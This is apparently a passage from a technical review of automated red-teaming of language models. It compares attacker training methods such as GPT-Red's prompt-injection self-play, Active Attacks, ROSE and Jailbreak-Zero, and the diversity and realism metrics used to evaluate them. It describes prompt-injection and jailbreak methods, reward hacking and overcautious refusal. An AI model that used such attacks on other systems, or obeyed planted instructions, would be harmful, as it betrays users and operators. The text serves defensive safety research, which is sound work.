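In all of these methods, one model has to both find new subjects and attack them successfully. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) separates these two tasks. First, a language model writes a long list of goals, either from scratch or from an existing collection of harmful requests. It also writes a criterion for each goal, which the judge turns into a yes-or-no question. For the library, the goals might include finding out who borrowed a certain book and whether a certain reader owes money. The researchers then train an attacker to reach whichever goal it is given.

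The attacker makes several attempts at each goal and can see its earlier ones. Its reward is a product:

success × similarity to an example × difference from earlier attempts × length factor

The similarity factor applies to the first attempt and keeps it close to a sample request for the goal. The difference factor applies to later attempts. In the full version of the method, it compares style rather than subject as far as possible, so that the attacker can't keep reusing one successful trick. The length factor discourages padding, since adding irrelevant text is an easy way to make a prompt different.

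Multiplying the factors stops the attacker from neglecting any of them. A success score of 0.9 and a difference score of 0.1 have an average of 0.5 but a product of only 0.09. (ROSE's training algorithm, MOPPO, combines its objectives in another way, which a later section explains.)

Beutel and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo, with attackers about the size of GPT-3.5. They trained three attackers with each method. Higher numbers in the table's last column mean more varied prompts.

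| Attacker | Attack success rate | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning, one example | 1% | 0.24 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 |
| Curiosity-driven | 69% | 0.08 |
| Given goals, trained on single attempts | 89% | 0.11 |
| Given goals, trained on several attempts | 86% | 0.15 |
| Given goals, trained to vary its style | 79% | 0.14 |

The attackers with goals succeeded somewhat less often, but their attacks were much more varied. However, the attacks often didn't match the goals. The success rates in the table come from a general moderation filter, which flags any kind of unsafe text. By the criteria for each goal, the attacker trained on single attempts succeeded only 15% of the time, and those trained on several attempts succeeded 3% of the time.

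The reward allowed this because its success factor was the average of the filter's score and the score for the goal, so an attacker that provoked unsafe text on the wrong subject could still get half the maximum. Beutel and colleagues mention that they could have multiplied these two scores as well. An answer on the wrong subject would then have scored almost nothing, but the attacker might also have found it harder to get started.

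*PROBE* (2026) is a more recent example of many successes with limited coverage. Its attacker models talk to an agent, a model that can use tools, and try to make it break any of 20 policies. One version received a smaller reward each time it provoked another violation of the same policy. It provoked 1,914 violations per 100 conversations, but these covered only 11 of the policies, compared with 7 for an untrained attacker. Reducing the reward for repetition discourages an attacker from dwelling on one failure, but gives it no information about how to find others.

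### Changing the target during training

Yun and colleagues' Active Attacks instead removes the old rewards by training the target to refuse attacks that have worked. Suppose the library's attacker discovers that questions about neighbours' novels work. After a while, the library trains the target to refuse them, so their score drops from 0.9 to nearly zero. The attacker then has to try other questions, perhaps about unpaid fines, until the library trains the target to refuse those too.

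Their attacker starts from a method called a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. Its aim is to write prompts in the proportions given earlier, π_ref(x) × exp(R / β). For each prompt, the training loss is

( log π(x) + log Z − log[ π_ref(x) × exp(R / β) ] )²

where Z is a constant that the algorithm learns. The loss is zero for every prompt when the proportions are exactly right. This has the same optimum as maximising the reward with a KL penalty, but the algorithm can also learn from stored prompts, so a success from an hour ago still counts.

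Even this attacker got stuck. Yun and colleagues print three of its prompts, and all three ask how to find out where somebody lives. Active Attacks therefore interrupts the training at regular intervals:

1. The program collects the prompts that have provoked unsafe answers.
2. The target model writes a refusal to each of them, under an instruction to refuse.
3. The program fine-tunes the target on these pairs of prompts and refusals.
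4. The attacker returns to its original state and loses its stored prompts, though the program keeps them in an overall collection.

Without the reset, an attacker that has specialised in home addresses would carry that focus into the next round. There are five rounds by default, and the variety of the prompts stopped growing after the fifth. With a small target model, the repairs added 1 hour and 18 minutes, or 5.76%, to about 22 and a half hours of training.

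Yun and colleagues compared methods by fine-tuning four small models on 1,024 prompts from each kind of attacker, then testing them on prompts from the various attackers. The defence rate is the share of prompts that get a safe answer.

| Source of the prompts used for fine-tuning | Average defence rate |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 39.59% |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 82.86% |
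| GFlowNet | 91.00% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.71% |

They also tested Active Attacks and the plain GFlowNet attacker against targets fine-tuned on each other's prompts. The target fine-tuned on prompts from Active Attacks gave unsafe answers to only 0.07% of the GFlowNet attacker's prompts, while the target fine-tuned on the GFlowNet attacker's prompts gave unsafe answers to 31.28% of those from Active Attacks. This shows that Active Attacks found many failures that the plain GFlowNet attacker had missed. The two rates come from different attackers on different targets, so neither is a baseline for the other, although the abstract describes them as an improvement "from 0.07% to 31.28%", a gain of more than 400 times.

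A high defence rate is less meaningful if the model has simply learned to refuse more requests of all kinds. Yun and colleagues found hardly any loss on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, but such tests contain few requests that an overcautious model would refuse. One of the prompts they print is about whether it is wrong to dislike people of another race. Learning to refuse this question would raise the model's defence rate but make the model less useful to a teenager who wants an answer.

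The method also requires permission to fine-tune the target, which a tester outside the company rarely has. However, prompts found against one model can help make others safer. Llama 3.3 70B reached a defence rate of 99.28% after fine-tuning on prompts found against a model with 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 70.51% after fine-tuning on prompts from the plain GFlowNet attacker.

### GPT-Red

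OpenAI trains an attacker and its targets together, on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training used about as much computing power as some of the company's largest reinforcement learning runs.

GPT-Red mainly concerns prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions where a model will read them. If the library's model reads book reviews to recommend novels, a stranger could hide an instruction in a review, and the visitor who asks for a recommendation may never see it. ROSE studies a different threat, in which the harmful answer responds to the user's own request. GPT-Red also practises on "direct" injections, in which a chat message tries to override higher-ranking instructions, and on harmful requests from users, though Wallace and colleagues say that it has had less training on those requests.

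Its training method is self-play, in which the attacker and the models that defend against it improve by competing. One round goes as follows:

1. The program picks a task, such as answering a question from search results, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what the attacker should achieve, for instance getting the defender to send private data to a stranger.
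3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises. Only its final version counts.
4. Automatic checks, some of them made by language models, decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of zero.
5. The program inserts a valid attack and lets the defender continue its task.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing the original task, so it can't win by refusing to do anything.
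7. The training algorithm updates both models.

Without the validity checks, an attacker could win by cheating. Someone who writes a malicious web page controls the page, but not the browser or the user's settings. GPT-Red may therefore change only one tool result, such as an email or search result, or a small set of unprotected files. The checks can also limit an attack's length or require the attack to match the format of the surrounding material. For harmful requests from users, they reject conversations that a user would not plausibly write.

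Wallace and colleagues also saw mode collapse in early experiments, where an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They then used a population of defenders with different strengths, so that no single trick would work on all of them. In one test with nine defenders, attacks devised for one model often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

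OpenAI's July 2026 post *GPT‑Red* compares the attacker model of the same name with human testers. On a copy of a public prompt-injection competition with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios.

Not all of that gap comes from the special training. GPT-5.5, which had none, roughly matched the human testers when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and did considerably better when it could practise on the target first. The scenarios were also ready-made, and Wallace and colleagues note that people may be better at inventing new scenarios and new kinds of attack. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal for safety reasons, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

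### Comparing models that faced different attackers

An attacker that adapts to its target makes scores harder to compare. Suppose the library is choosing between models C and D and trains a separate attacker against each. C's attacker succeeds with 20% of its prompts and D's with 10%, so D looks safer. The library then swaps the attackers to see whether the difference comes from the models or from the attackers.

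| | Attacker trained against C | Attacker trained against D |
|---|---|---|
| Model C | 20% | 15% |
| Model D | 30% | 10% |

C's attacker does better against D than D's own attacker does. D's low score came from an attacker that had learned badly, so the score was not a good reason for the library to prefer D.

Apart from judging errors, a trained attacker's success rate is a lower bound on the best possible attacker's success rate. The best possible attacker would therefore succeed at least 20% of the time against C and at least 30% against D. These bounds don't establish which model is safer, because a better attacker might raise either of them.

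An attacker's skill can vary a lot between training runs. In Beutel and colleagues' experiment, three curiosity-driven attackers trained with the same method against the same target had an average success rate of 69%, plus or minus 42 percentage points. If two targets were each tested with one attacker, a ten-point difference between them could not be distinguished from this variation. Giving every attacker the same number of queries or training steps, as Yun and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues do, makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove the variation between runs.

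An attacker can shift the result even without training. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), researchers changed only the material they gave the attacker model. The targets' average rate of reward hacking (gaming the measure of success in a task) fell when the attacker received a real codebase for inspiration, and rose when it received records of the target's behaviour on related tests. Harmful compliance and sycophancy did not change consistently.

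GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained to resist GPT-Red's attacks, has very different failure rates on different sets of attacks. OpenAI says that it fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. But on sets of attacks that Wallace and colleagues held back from its training, it failed on 11% to just under 50%, depending on the set. These sets contain other kinds of injection, and the researchers had selected attacks already known to work. A competitor's score would be comparable with one of these figures only if the competitor had faced the same attacks.

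Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published claims about which system is safer rest on "apples-to-oranges comparisons" of this sort. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) agrees but objects that their argument is only qualitative and doesn't measure how much evidence is missing.

One partial solution is to pool the prompts from all the attackers and send the whole pool to every model. If the library takes equal numbers from its two attackers, C fails on 17.5% of the prompts and D on 20%. However, the pool is a fixed list, so it will become outdated like any other. If the library later sends it to a new model, E, that model will probably look safer than C and D, because neither attacker was trained to find E's weaknesses.

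## Telling a new topic from a new wording

An attacker that finds twenty kinds of leak is more useful to the library than one that finds a single kind and rewords the same prompt twenty times. Researchers measure variety with formulas because thousands of prompts are too many to read by hand. ROSE scores variety in words, sentences and topics separately. All three scores are also part of the attacker's reward, so a flaw in one can distort the attacker's training as well as the results.

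### Words and sentences

The score for words, token-level diversity, uses BLEU, a measure from machine translation. BLEU reflects how many of a text's words and short word sequences also occur in a reference text. Self-BLEU takes the references from the same collection, so it compares each prompt p with the other prompts p′. ROSE subtracts the result from one:

D_token(p) = 1 − average of BLEU(p, p′)

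Suppose the library's attacker has already asked, "Which novel did my neighbour borrow?" If it next writes, "Which fine did my neighbour pay?", four of the six words are the same, so the diversity is 0.33 when we count only single words. If it instead writes, "Tell me what the man next door took out," no words are the same and the diversity is 1. The reworded prompt gets the higher score even though it asks for the same loan record as the original, while the prompt about the fine asks for a new kind of private information.

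Researchers still use word overlap widely. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) has a single-word version as its main diversity score, to stay consistent with earlier work.

Sentence-level diversity relies on an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With e(p) for the vector of prompt p, the score is

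D_sent(p) = 1 − average of cos( e(p), e(p′) )

where p′ now covers only the k nearest neighbours of p, for some fixed number k. A good embedding model should place the two questions about the neighbour's loan close together. But the vector also reflects the tone, setting and form of a text, so a poem and an email about the same crime can be far apart. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) makes a similar objection, that variety in embeddings doesn't guarantee variety in the category of risk.

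### A safety classifier as a measure of topic

For topic-level diversity, ROSE replaces the general embedding model with Llama Guard 3 1B, a language model from Meta with about a billion parameters, trained as a safety classifier. Given a conversation, it writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by codes for the categories of harm involved. *Llama Guard 3 1B* lists 13 categories, including violent crimes, privacy, hate and specialised advice.

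Before a language model writes a token, it computes a vector called the hidden state, from which its output layer calculates a probability for every possible token. ROSE ignores the classifier's verdict and keeps the last hidden state, h(p, r), for the prompt p and the target's answer r together. The score has the same form as before:

D_topic(p, r) = 1 − average of cos( h(p, r), h(p′, r′) )

where the average again covers the k nearest neighbours. Including the answer makes sense because a harmless-looking question can draw out a harmful reply.

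There is good reason to expect such a vector to reflect the topic. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) explain in *LlamaGuard 3-1B-INT4* that the fine-tuning of Llama Guard models penalises errors only in the output, meaning the verdict and the category codes, which need just 20 of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Fine-tuning therefore trains the classifier to distinguish fraud from self-harm, but not to record whether the request was a poem or an email.

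Ding and colleagues illustrate this with prompts from CALM, the attacker with a bonus for rare tokens. The topic score is 0.03 while the subject stays on medical advice and rises to 0.56 when the subject changes to a category of crime. The word and sentence scores barely differ between the two cases.

*RedTopic* gives more examples of CALM's output. One prompt is about an assassin in London, another about a team of assassins entering a dentist's office, and a third about an armed gang attacking an activist's home. All three are about violent crime, though the characters and settings differ.

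### The scores on GPT-4o

Ding and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-4o, using 10,240 prompts per method. The fixed-prompt benchmarks had topic scores between 0.10 and 0.24, while the earlier trained attackers scored only 0.04 to 0.07, even though their prompts varied in wording. These averages are far below 0.56 because most prompts in a large collection have close neighbours. The benchmarks' higher scores are unsurprising, since their designers started from lists of different harms.

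*RedTopic* reports the scores on GPT-4o for successful prompts only:

| Source of prompts | Words | Sentences | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakV-28K | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Latent-Jailbreak | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Wild-Jailbreak, first set | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Wild-Jailbreak, second set | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| ASTRAL | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
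| Curiosity-driven | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| DiveR-CT | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| CALM | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| RedTopic | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.14 |

The first four rows are stored lists of prompts. Their word scores are close to zero because they put many different requests into the same long templates. ASTRAL uses a language model to write prompts for given categories of harm, without reinforcement learning. Its topic score is practically the same as RedTopic's.

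The stored lists score much lower here than in the comparison of all prompts. This may be because GPT-4o fails on only a few of the topics the lists cover. If so, a list's range of topics would be a poor guide to the range of failures it finds.

The topic scores in the table also depend on how many prompts succeeded. Suppose two attackers cover the same ten topics evenly, one with 20 successes and the other with 2,000. Two prompts are 0.02 apart if they share a topic and 0.5 apart if they don't, and the score is the average distance from each prompt to its five nearest neighbours. The first attacker has two prompts per topic, so four of the five neighbours come from other topics and the score is 0.40. The second has 200 per topic, so all five neighbours share the prompt's topic and the score is 0.02, about a twentieth of the first attacker's.

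On GPT-4o, about 8,500 of CALM's prompts succeeded, compared with about 2,400 of RedTopic's, and this difference favours RedTopic on the topic score. Against a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, RedTopic succeeded about twice as often as CALM and had a lower topic score (0.07 against 0.08). The lower score could reflect a real trade-off between success and variety, or it could result from the number of successes.

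Equal-sized samples would help tell these apart. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) draws 100 random fixed-size subsets of each method's successes and averages their word-overlap scores. The comparison of all 10,240 prompts doesn't need this sampling, because every method contributes the same number.

### Does the score follow the topic?

*RedTopic* tests the measure directly on prompts from JailbreakV-28K. Some sets put many harmful topics into a single template, and others put a single topic (economic harm, health advice or malware) into many templates. A good topic score should be high for the first kind of set and low for the second. The test also covers two other safety classifiers, DuoGuard and Qwen3Guard.

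| Basis of the score | One template, many topics | One topic, many templates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.11 to 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| DuoGuard | 0.11 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.17 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.12 to 0.26 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| Sentence embedding | 0.21 to 0.27 | 0.26 to 0.50 |
| Word overlap | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.09 |

Llama Guard passes, and the word and sentence scores fail in the way Ding and colleagues predicted. The other two classifiers also fail. DuoGuard gives the prompts about economic harm a higher score than any of the sets with many topics. So a safety classifier's hidden state doesn't always give a good topic score, and the evidence that Llama Guard's does comes from three topics and three templates in one dataset. A next step would be to repeat the test with the larger Llama Guard 3 8B, which wrongly flags 4% of safe texts in Meta's own English test data, compared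 with 9% for the 1B model.

The test also gives little evidence about differences within a category. Meta puts fraud, arson, drug production, labour trafficking and hacking under non-violent crimes. An attacker that moves from arson to hacking has found a new topic, but the classifier can give the correct code without distinguishing the two. The classifier's hidden states for the two topics may still differ, since it started as a general language model, but its fine-tuning gives no reason to expect a large difference.

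Harms outside the classifier's categories are even harder to distinguish. Meta's privacy category covers personal information that could undermine somebody's physical, digital or financial security. The title of a borrowed novel probably doesn't qualify, so the classifier may treat a leaked loan record much like an answer about opening hours. The library could add its own category for borrowing histories, but it would then have to check whether the vectors separate loans from fines. Prompts on different subjects, both within one category and outside all of them, would show how well the vectors separate subjects in each case, but RedTopic doesn't report such a test.

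### Does it also follow how unsafe the answer is?

Meta's description of *Llama Guard 3 8B*, in Microsoft's model catalogue, explains that the probability of the model's first token can serve as a score for how unsafe a text is. The output layer computes that probability from the hidden state. If h is the hidden state just before the verdict, then

log( P(unsafe) / P(safe) ) = (w_unsafe − w_safe) · h

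where each w is the output layer's list of weights for that token, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The vector must therefore contain the classifier's confidence that the answer is unsafe. Two answers about the same loan record, one a refusal and the other a leak, could end up far apart although the topic is the same.

Comparing only near neighbours reduces the problem, because in a large collection a refusal will mostly have other refusals as neighbours. Restricting the comparison to successful prompts also helps, but doesn't remove the problem, because other judges decide which prompts succeeded and Llama Guard may disagree with them.

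A tester could check this by writing a refusal, a mild answer and a severe answer for each of several topics, then measuring the distances between answers. If the distances within topics are nearly as large as those between topics, the score partly measures severity. The tester could also remove the component of h along w_unsafe − w_safe and see whether the ranking of methods changes. RedTopic reports neither check.

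### What an attacker can do with the score

An attacker rewarded for distance can earn the reward without finding new topics. It might write fluent but strange prompts that mix a recipe, a threat and a tax question, because few other texts have a similar hidden state. Meta warns that Llama Guard may be susceptible to adversarial attacks. ROSE's penalty for gibberish discourages broken text, but a strange prompt can still be grammatical.

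When the researchers added the topic score to the rewards of two older methods, the score rose from 0.02 to 0.05 for DiveR-CT and from 0.01 to 0.04 for CALM. The score would rise whether the attackers had found new topics or had only learned to change the classifier's vector.

To tell a new topic from a new wording, a tester needs a measure that wasn't used in training. People could sort a sample of prompts by subject without knowing which attacker wrote them. *RedTopic* has two partial substitutes. One is that its successful prompts are spread more evenly over standard categories of harm than those of the other trained attackers. This is independent evidence only if something other than Llama Guard assigned the categories.

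The researchers also fine-tuned a small model to refuse RedTopic's prompts and compared it with one fine-tuned on DiveR-CT's. Training on RedTopic's prompts raised the refusal rate on two outside collections of attacks by 25% on average. This is better evidence that the variety is real, because the outside collections don't depend on the classifier's vector. But as with Active Attacks, a model that had become overcautious in general could produce the same result.

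### Counting clusters instead

Other researchers group prompts by their sentence embeddings and count the groups. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) uses HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and leaves isolated points ungrouped. With a minimum of 15 prompts per cluster, HDBSCAN found 14 clusters among the successful requests from a cautious version of the attacker and 24 among those from an aggressive version.

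The aggressive version had more successes, so the algorithm could divide them into more clusters even without broader coverage. The paper describes the coverage of harm categories as comparable, and the aggressive version's successes were even more concentrated on medical and health-related themes. A cluster count thus tends to rise with the number of successes, while ROSE's topic score tends to fall.

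Clustering also has the weaknesses of the embedding it uses, so prompts on one topic written in two styles can form two clusters. Its advantage is that a person can read a few prompts from each cluster, name it, and merge clusters that cover the same topic.

ROSE's topic score offers nothing comparable to inspect, and it depends on each prompt's nearest neighbours rather than on the number of topics. If an attacker writes 200 prompts on each of 50 topics, every prompt's nearest neighbours will probably share its topic, and the score will be about as low as if all 10,000 prompts concerned one topic. The Vendi score, which Zhao and colleagues report for DiveR-CT, is closer to a count because it estimates the effective number of different items in a collection. A hundred copies of one prompt score 1, and a hundred prompts with nothing in common score 100. The Vendi score still needs a measure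 of similarity, and if that measure uses sentence embeddings, a change of style can still raise the score as a new topic would.

Rare failures are easy to miss with any of these methods. If 14 of the library's prompts reveal readers' home addresses, they are too few to form their own cluster when the minimum size is 15. They would also barely affect the average topic score, because they are one another's nearest neighbours. HDBSCAN may leave them among the ungrouped prompts, where a librarian could find them by reading.

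## Making test prompts resemble real use

An attacker model can cover many topics without writing a single prompt that a real user would send. Several groups therefore try to make their test prompts more realistic, but they mean different things by "realistic", and a prompt can be realistic in one sense but not in another.

### Four meanings of "realistic"

A realistic prompt might be one that:

- concerns an everyday situation, such as a late return
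- uses the kind of wording that people type into a chatbot
- appears in the test about as often as in real traffic
- is possible for a real attacker, who has limited access and limited patience

The situation behind the message "whats the book no 14 borrowed last wk" is ordinary, the wording is plausible, and any visitor could type it. But if half of the messages in a test looked like this, their frequency would be unrealistic, because only one message in 100,000 to the library asks about somebody else's loans. A 200-word legal threat demanding the same record keeps the ordinary situation but not the plausible wording.

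The limits on a real attacker matter most for prompt injection, so GPT-Red is allowed to change only material that an intruder could reach. In a chat window anyone can type anything, so the main limit is the number of attempts. Ding and colleagues train ROSE's attacker for 160 steps of 64 prompts, which sends the target model 10,240 prompts. The library would probably block a visitor who tried that, but a visitor who found a working prompt online would need only one attempt.

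### How ROSE uses everyday situations

Ding and colleagues designed ROSE mainly for the first kind of realism. Each attempt goes as follows:

1. The program picks a clean prompt, such as a phrase about drinking a whole bottle of black cherry juice.
2. A template turns the phrase into an instruction. It tells the attacker model to write a short request that would get a language model to produce something harmful, unethical or illegal about that situation.
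3. The attacker writes a test prompt of at most 40 tokens.
4. The target model answers, in at most 200 tokens if it is a commercial model and 100 if it is an open one.
5. The program scores the result. One of the scores is the consistency reward, which is higher when the answer stays close to the original situation.

The attacker is a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, which at first can't use a bare phrase effectively. Training collapsed without the template, but when it was included, the attacker was writing effective prompts within a few rounds.

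The paper lists as possible sources of clean prompts existing datasets (it cites a collection of Reddit posts), a program that generates topics, and logs of chatbot conversations. The clean prompts it prints read like titles of posts about mishaps, such as faking one's own death or uploading all of one's contacts to a public database.

The consistency reward is

R_consis(q, r) = cos( e(q), e(r) )

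where q is the clean prompt, r is the target's answer and e is the sentence embedding from the previous section.

The paper's case study contains one success and one failure. The success has a clean prompt about persuading a friend to go on a ride. The attacker asks for a message in which a criminal invites a friend on a reckless trip in a stolen car, and the target writes an excited message about speed and a stolen car, with a consistency of 0.28. The failure has a clean prompt about standing up too fast. The attacker asks for a legal document in which a chief executive blames a worker for an injury, and the answer begins like a court filing. The consistency is only 0.01, although the judge scored the answer 0.98 out of 1 for harm.

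The reward clearly separates these two cases. Even a success, such as the 0.28 here, is unlikely to score near 1, because a short phrase contains little besides its subject, while a long answer also has a tone and a form.

Ding and colleagues also print prompts that three attackers wrote for the same six clean prompts. The attacker trained with plain reinforcement learning always wrote about hacking, and CALM's always wrote about assassins. ROSE's prompts matched the situations in the clean prompts, such as a pregnancy announcement or a phone's contact list. The difference is striking, though six chosen examples are not much evidence.

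### What the consistency reward misses

The formula for the consistency reward doesn't include the attacker's prompt, so two test prompts that produce the same answer get the same reward, however they are worded. For example, if the clean prompt is about returning a book late, a visitor's plain question and a rambling order to write a disgraced librarian's confession would score the same if both produced the reply that Mrs Hill's novel is nine days overdue.

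The reward uses the target's answer for good reason. If it compared the clean prompt with the test prompt instead, the attacker could score well by copying the phrase about the late book and then asking for something unrelated. But the existing reward has a similar weakness, because the attacker can tell the target to keep mentioning the late book.

The clean prompts are also things that people tell each other, not requests to a chatbot. Someone who posts about faking their own death may never ask a chatbot for help with it. Taking clean prompts from chat logs would solve only part of this problem, because how often a harmless situation comes up is a poor guide to how often people make harmful requests about it. If 30% of the library's messages are about opening hours, 30% of the test prompts would be harmful requests about opening hours, which real visitors may never send.

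The 40-token limit makes the wording less realistic. All eight ROSE prompts in the paper's case studies break off mid-sentence, apparently because the attacker ran out of tokens, whereas real users only sometimes send unfinished prompts. Three of the eight are the opening lines of a story or an advertisement rather than requests. The target model also has to infer the missing text, so an unsafe answer may partly reflect that inference.

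The 40-token limit is reasonable, since it allows roughly 30 words, and users wrote about 21 words per message in the 1,000 real conversations that Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) collected in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*. Ding and colleagues also tried other limits. With 80 tokens, the attacker learned faster at first, but training later became unstable and consistency improved less. With 20, training was steadier but slower.

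None of ROSE's rewards measures how closely a test prompt resembles what users write. The nearest is a gibberish detector's score, but a polished press release would pass that detector at least as easily as a user's hurried question. The KL penalty keeps the attacker's style close to Gemma's, which is a language model's style rather than a user's. When Ding and colleagues tested targets with defensive standing instructions, they also told the attacker to hide its intentions behind creative templates, which takes the wording even further from an ordinary user's.

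A generator's instructions can address wording more directly. For SSP-Bench, Deniz and colleagues tell the generator to write prompts of one to three sentences and fewer than 500 characters, without role-play or hypothetical framing. But some real users role-play, so the ban makes the prompts simpler than real traffic. The instructions also don't include a comparison with users' messages.

A realistic setting can also disguise a harmful question. *AutoRed* (2025) describes attack prompts that use professional roles, such as engineer or pharmacist, and technical contexts to make harmful questions more credible. The realistic setting helps those attacks succeed, but in ROSE it seems to have the opposite effect, since attack success rises when the consistency reward is removed, as the next section explains.

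### Policies instead of example harms

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, describes a method that does measure wording. The method starts from policies, each defining a whole category of harm. A policy for the library might forbid disclosing any reader's personal information, and the attacker could then choose among loans, fines and addresses. This restricts the attacker less than assigning it a topic, but gives it more direction than assigning none.

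Hu and colleagues use 14 policies from Llama Guard. The basic version of their method needs no training:

1. The attacker, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, reads a policy and writes 20,000 prompts.
2. The target model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, answers each prompt five times.
3. A larger Llama Guard model than ROSE's judges whether each answer violates the policy.
4. A prompt counts as successful only if all five answers do.

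If each answer independently has an 80% chance of being unsafe, the prompt passes the last step only 33% of the time. The paper's headline success rates, 99.5% against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, use a much easier criterion. They were measured on 200 harmful requests, and a request counts as a success if any of 30 prompts draws a harmful answer.

The paper has separate measures for coverage, diversity and fidelity. With P policies and L languages, coverage is

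coverage = (1 / PL) × number of policy–language pairs with x > N

where x is the number of unique successful prompts for a pair. A prompt is unique if its overlap in word pairs with every earlier success is below one third. Hu and colleagues set N at 1,000 successes in 10,000 attempts, so a policy counts as covered if the success rate is above 10%. This makes coverage a blunt measure. An attacker that found 900 different ways to extract readers' addresses would get no credit for them.

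Diversity is the number of topics among 1,000 successful prompts, averaged over the pairs. A program embeds the prompts and counts the clusters. The fixed sample size mostly keeps the count from rising with the number of successes, but if an attacker has fewer than 1,000, the program uses all of them. As with other cluster counts, prompts on the same topic can be counted as different topics because their styles differ.

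### Measuring the resemblance to users' prompts

Fidelity is meant to show how closely the generated prompts resemble what users write. It depends on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. In general,

PPL = exp( −average of log π(next token | earlier tokens) )

Hu and colleagues fine-tune GPT-2 on English prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT and shared online. The resulting model has learned what such users tend to type. They then calculate

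fidelity = average over policies of PPL(real prompts) / PPL(generated prompts)

The untrained attacker scores 0.475, so its prompts are about twice as surprising to the model as real ones.

Bland text can score higher than real prompts on this measure because people make typos, mention unusual names and paste in code, all of which tend to raise perplexity. If real prompts have a perplexity of 40 and an attacker writes only generic sentences with a perplexity of 20, its fidelity is 2, while the real prompts would score 1. No score in the paper exceeds 0.553, so none of its attackers has outscored real prompts. But even an increase from 0.475 to 0.5 could come from blander prompts instead of more lifelike ones.

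The measure also depends on a prompt's subject as well as its wording. Few ShareGPT prompts are likely to be about weapons, so the model will assign a low probability to a question about them even if a real person typed it. Rewarding fidelity therefore makes the attacker more likely to write about harmless subjects as well as to imitate users' wording. Real harmful requests would be a better comparison, though they are harder to collect.

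Fidelity does not measure how often users would write a prompt, because perplexity is an average per token and so ignores length. A 20-token prompt and a 100-token prompt can both have a perplexity of 10, although the tuned model estimates that users would write the first with probability 10⁻²⁰ and the second with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The paper's sample prompts about violent crime are all longer than 100 words, about five times the length of the average message in Liu and colleagues' conversations.

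To make prompts more like users', Hu and colleagues mix the attacker's predictions with those of a model tuned on user prompts. The probability of each next token becomes

(1 − α) × p_attack + α × π_user

where the mixing weight α sets the influence of the user model. Suppose the attacker gives "pls" a probability of 0.01% and the user model gives it 2%. With α = 0.2, the mixture gives it about 0.4%, forty times the attacker's own figure. If the attacker gives "meticulously" a probability of 10% and the user model gives it almost none, the mixture gives it about 8%. The mixture thus makes users' words much more likely but removes few of the attacker's.

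| Mixing weight α | Policies covered, of 14 | Attack success rate | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 21.1% | 196.1 | 0.475 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 18.9% | 188.8 | 0.483 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 12.6% | 175.9 | 0.498 |

At α = 0.2, fidelity is 5% higher and the success rate is 40% lower. The target may handle ordinary wording better than elaborate attacks, or the user model, which isn't given the attacker's goal, may steer some prompts away from anything harmful. A tester could find out by having people check whether the mixed prompts still contain requests the target should refuse.

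Training gives a better trade-off. Hu and colleagues use direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred text in each pair more likely. They first trained the attacker to produce successful prompts rather than unsuccessful ones. This raised the success rate from 21.1% to 56.2% but lowered fidelity from 0.475 to 0.433, so training for success alone moved the attacker further from users' wording, at least by this measure. ROSE has no term to prevent such a shift.

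They then added pairs in which both prompts had succeeded but the preferred one was less surprising under the tuned GPT-2. In relative terms, fidelity rose 28%, to 0.553, while the success rate fell only 9%, to 50.9%. Some of this gain is expected, because they used the same model to choose the pairs and measure fidelity. An independent test would be to have people try to tell the attacker's prompts from real ones.

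Another trained version, which also learned from more varied examples, beat the untrained attacker on every measure. It covered 12 policies and 321 topics, with a success rate of 48.4% and a fidelity of 0.506. Hu and colleagues call their method Pareto optimal, but beating the untrained attacker doesn't establish that, because some other attacker could still do better on every measure.

### Attacks that people have already tried

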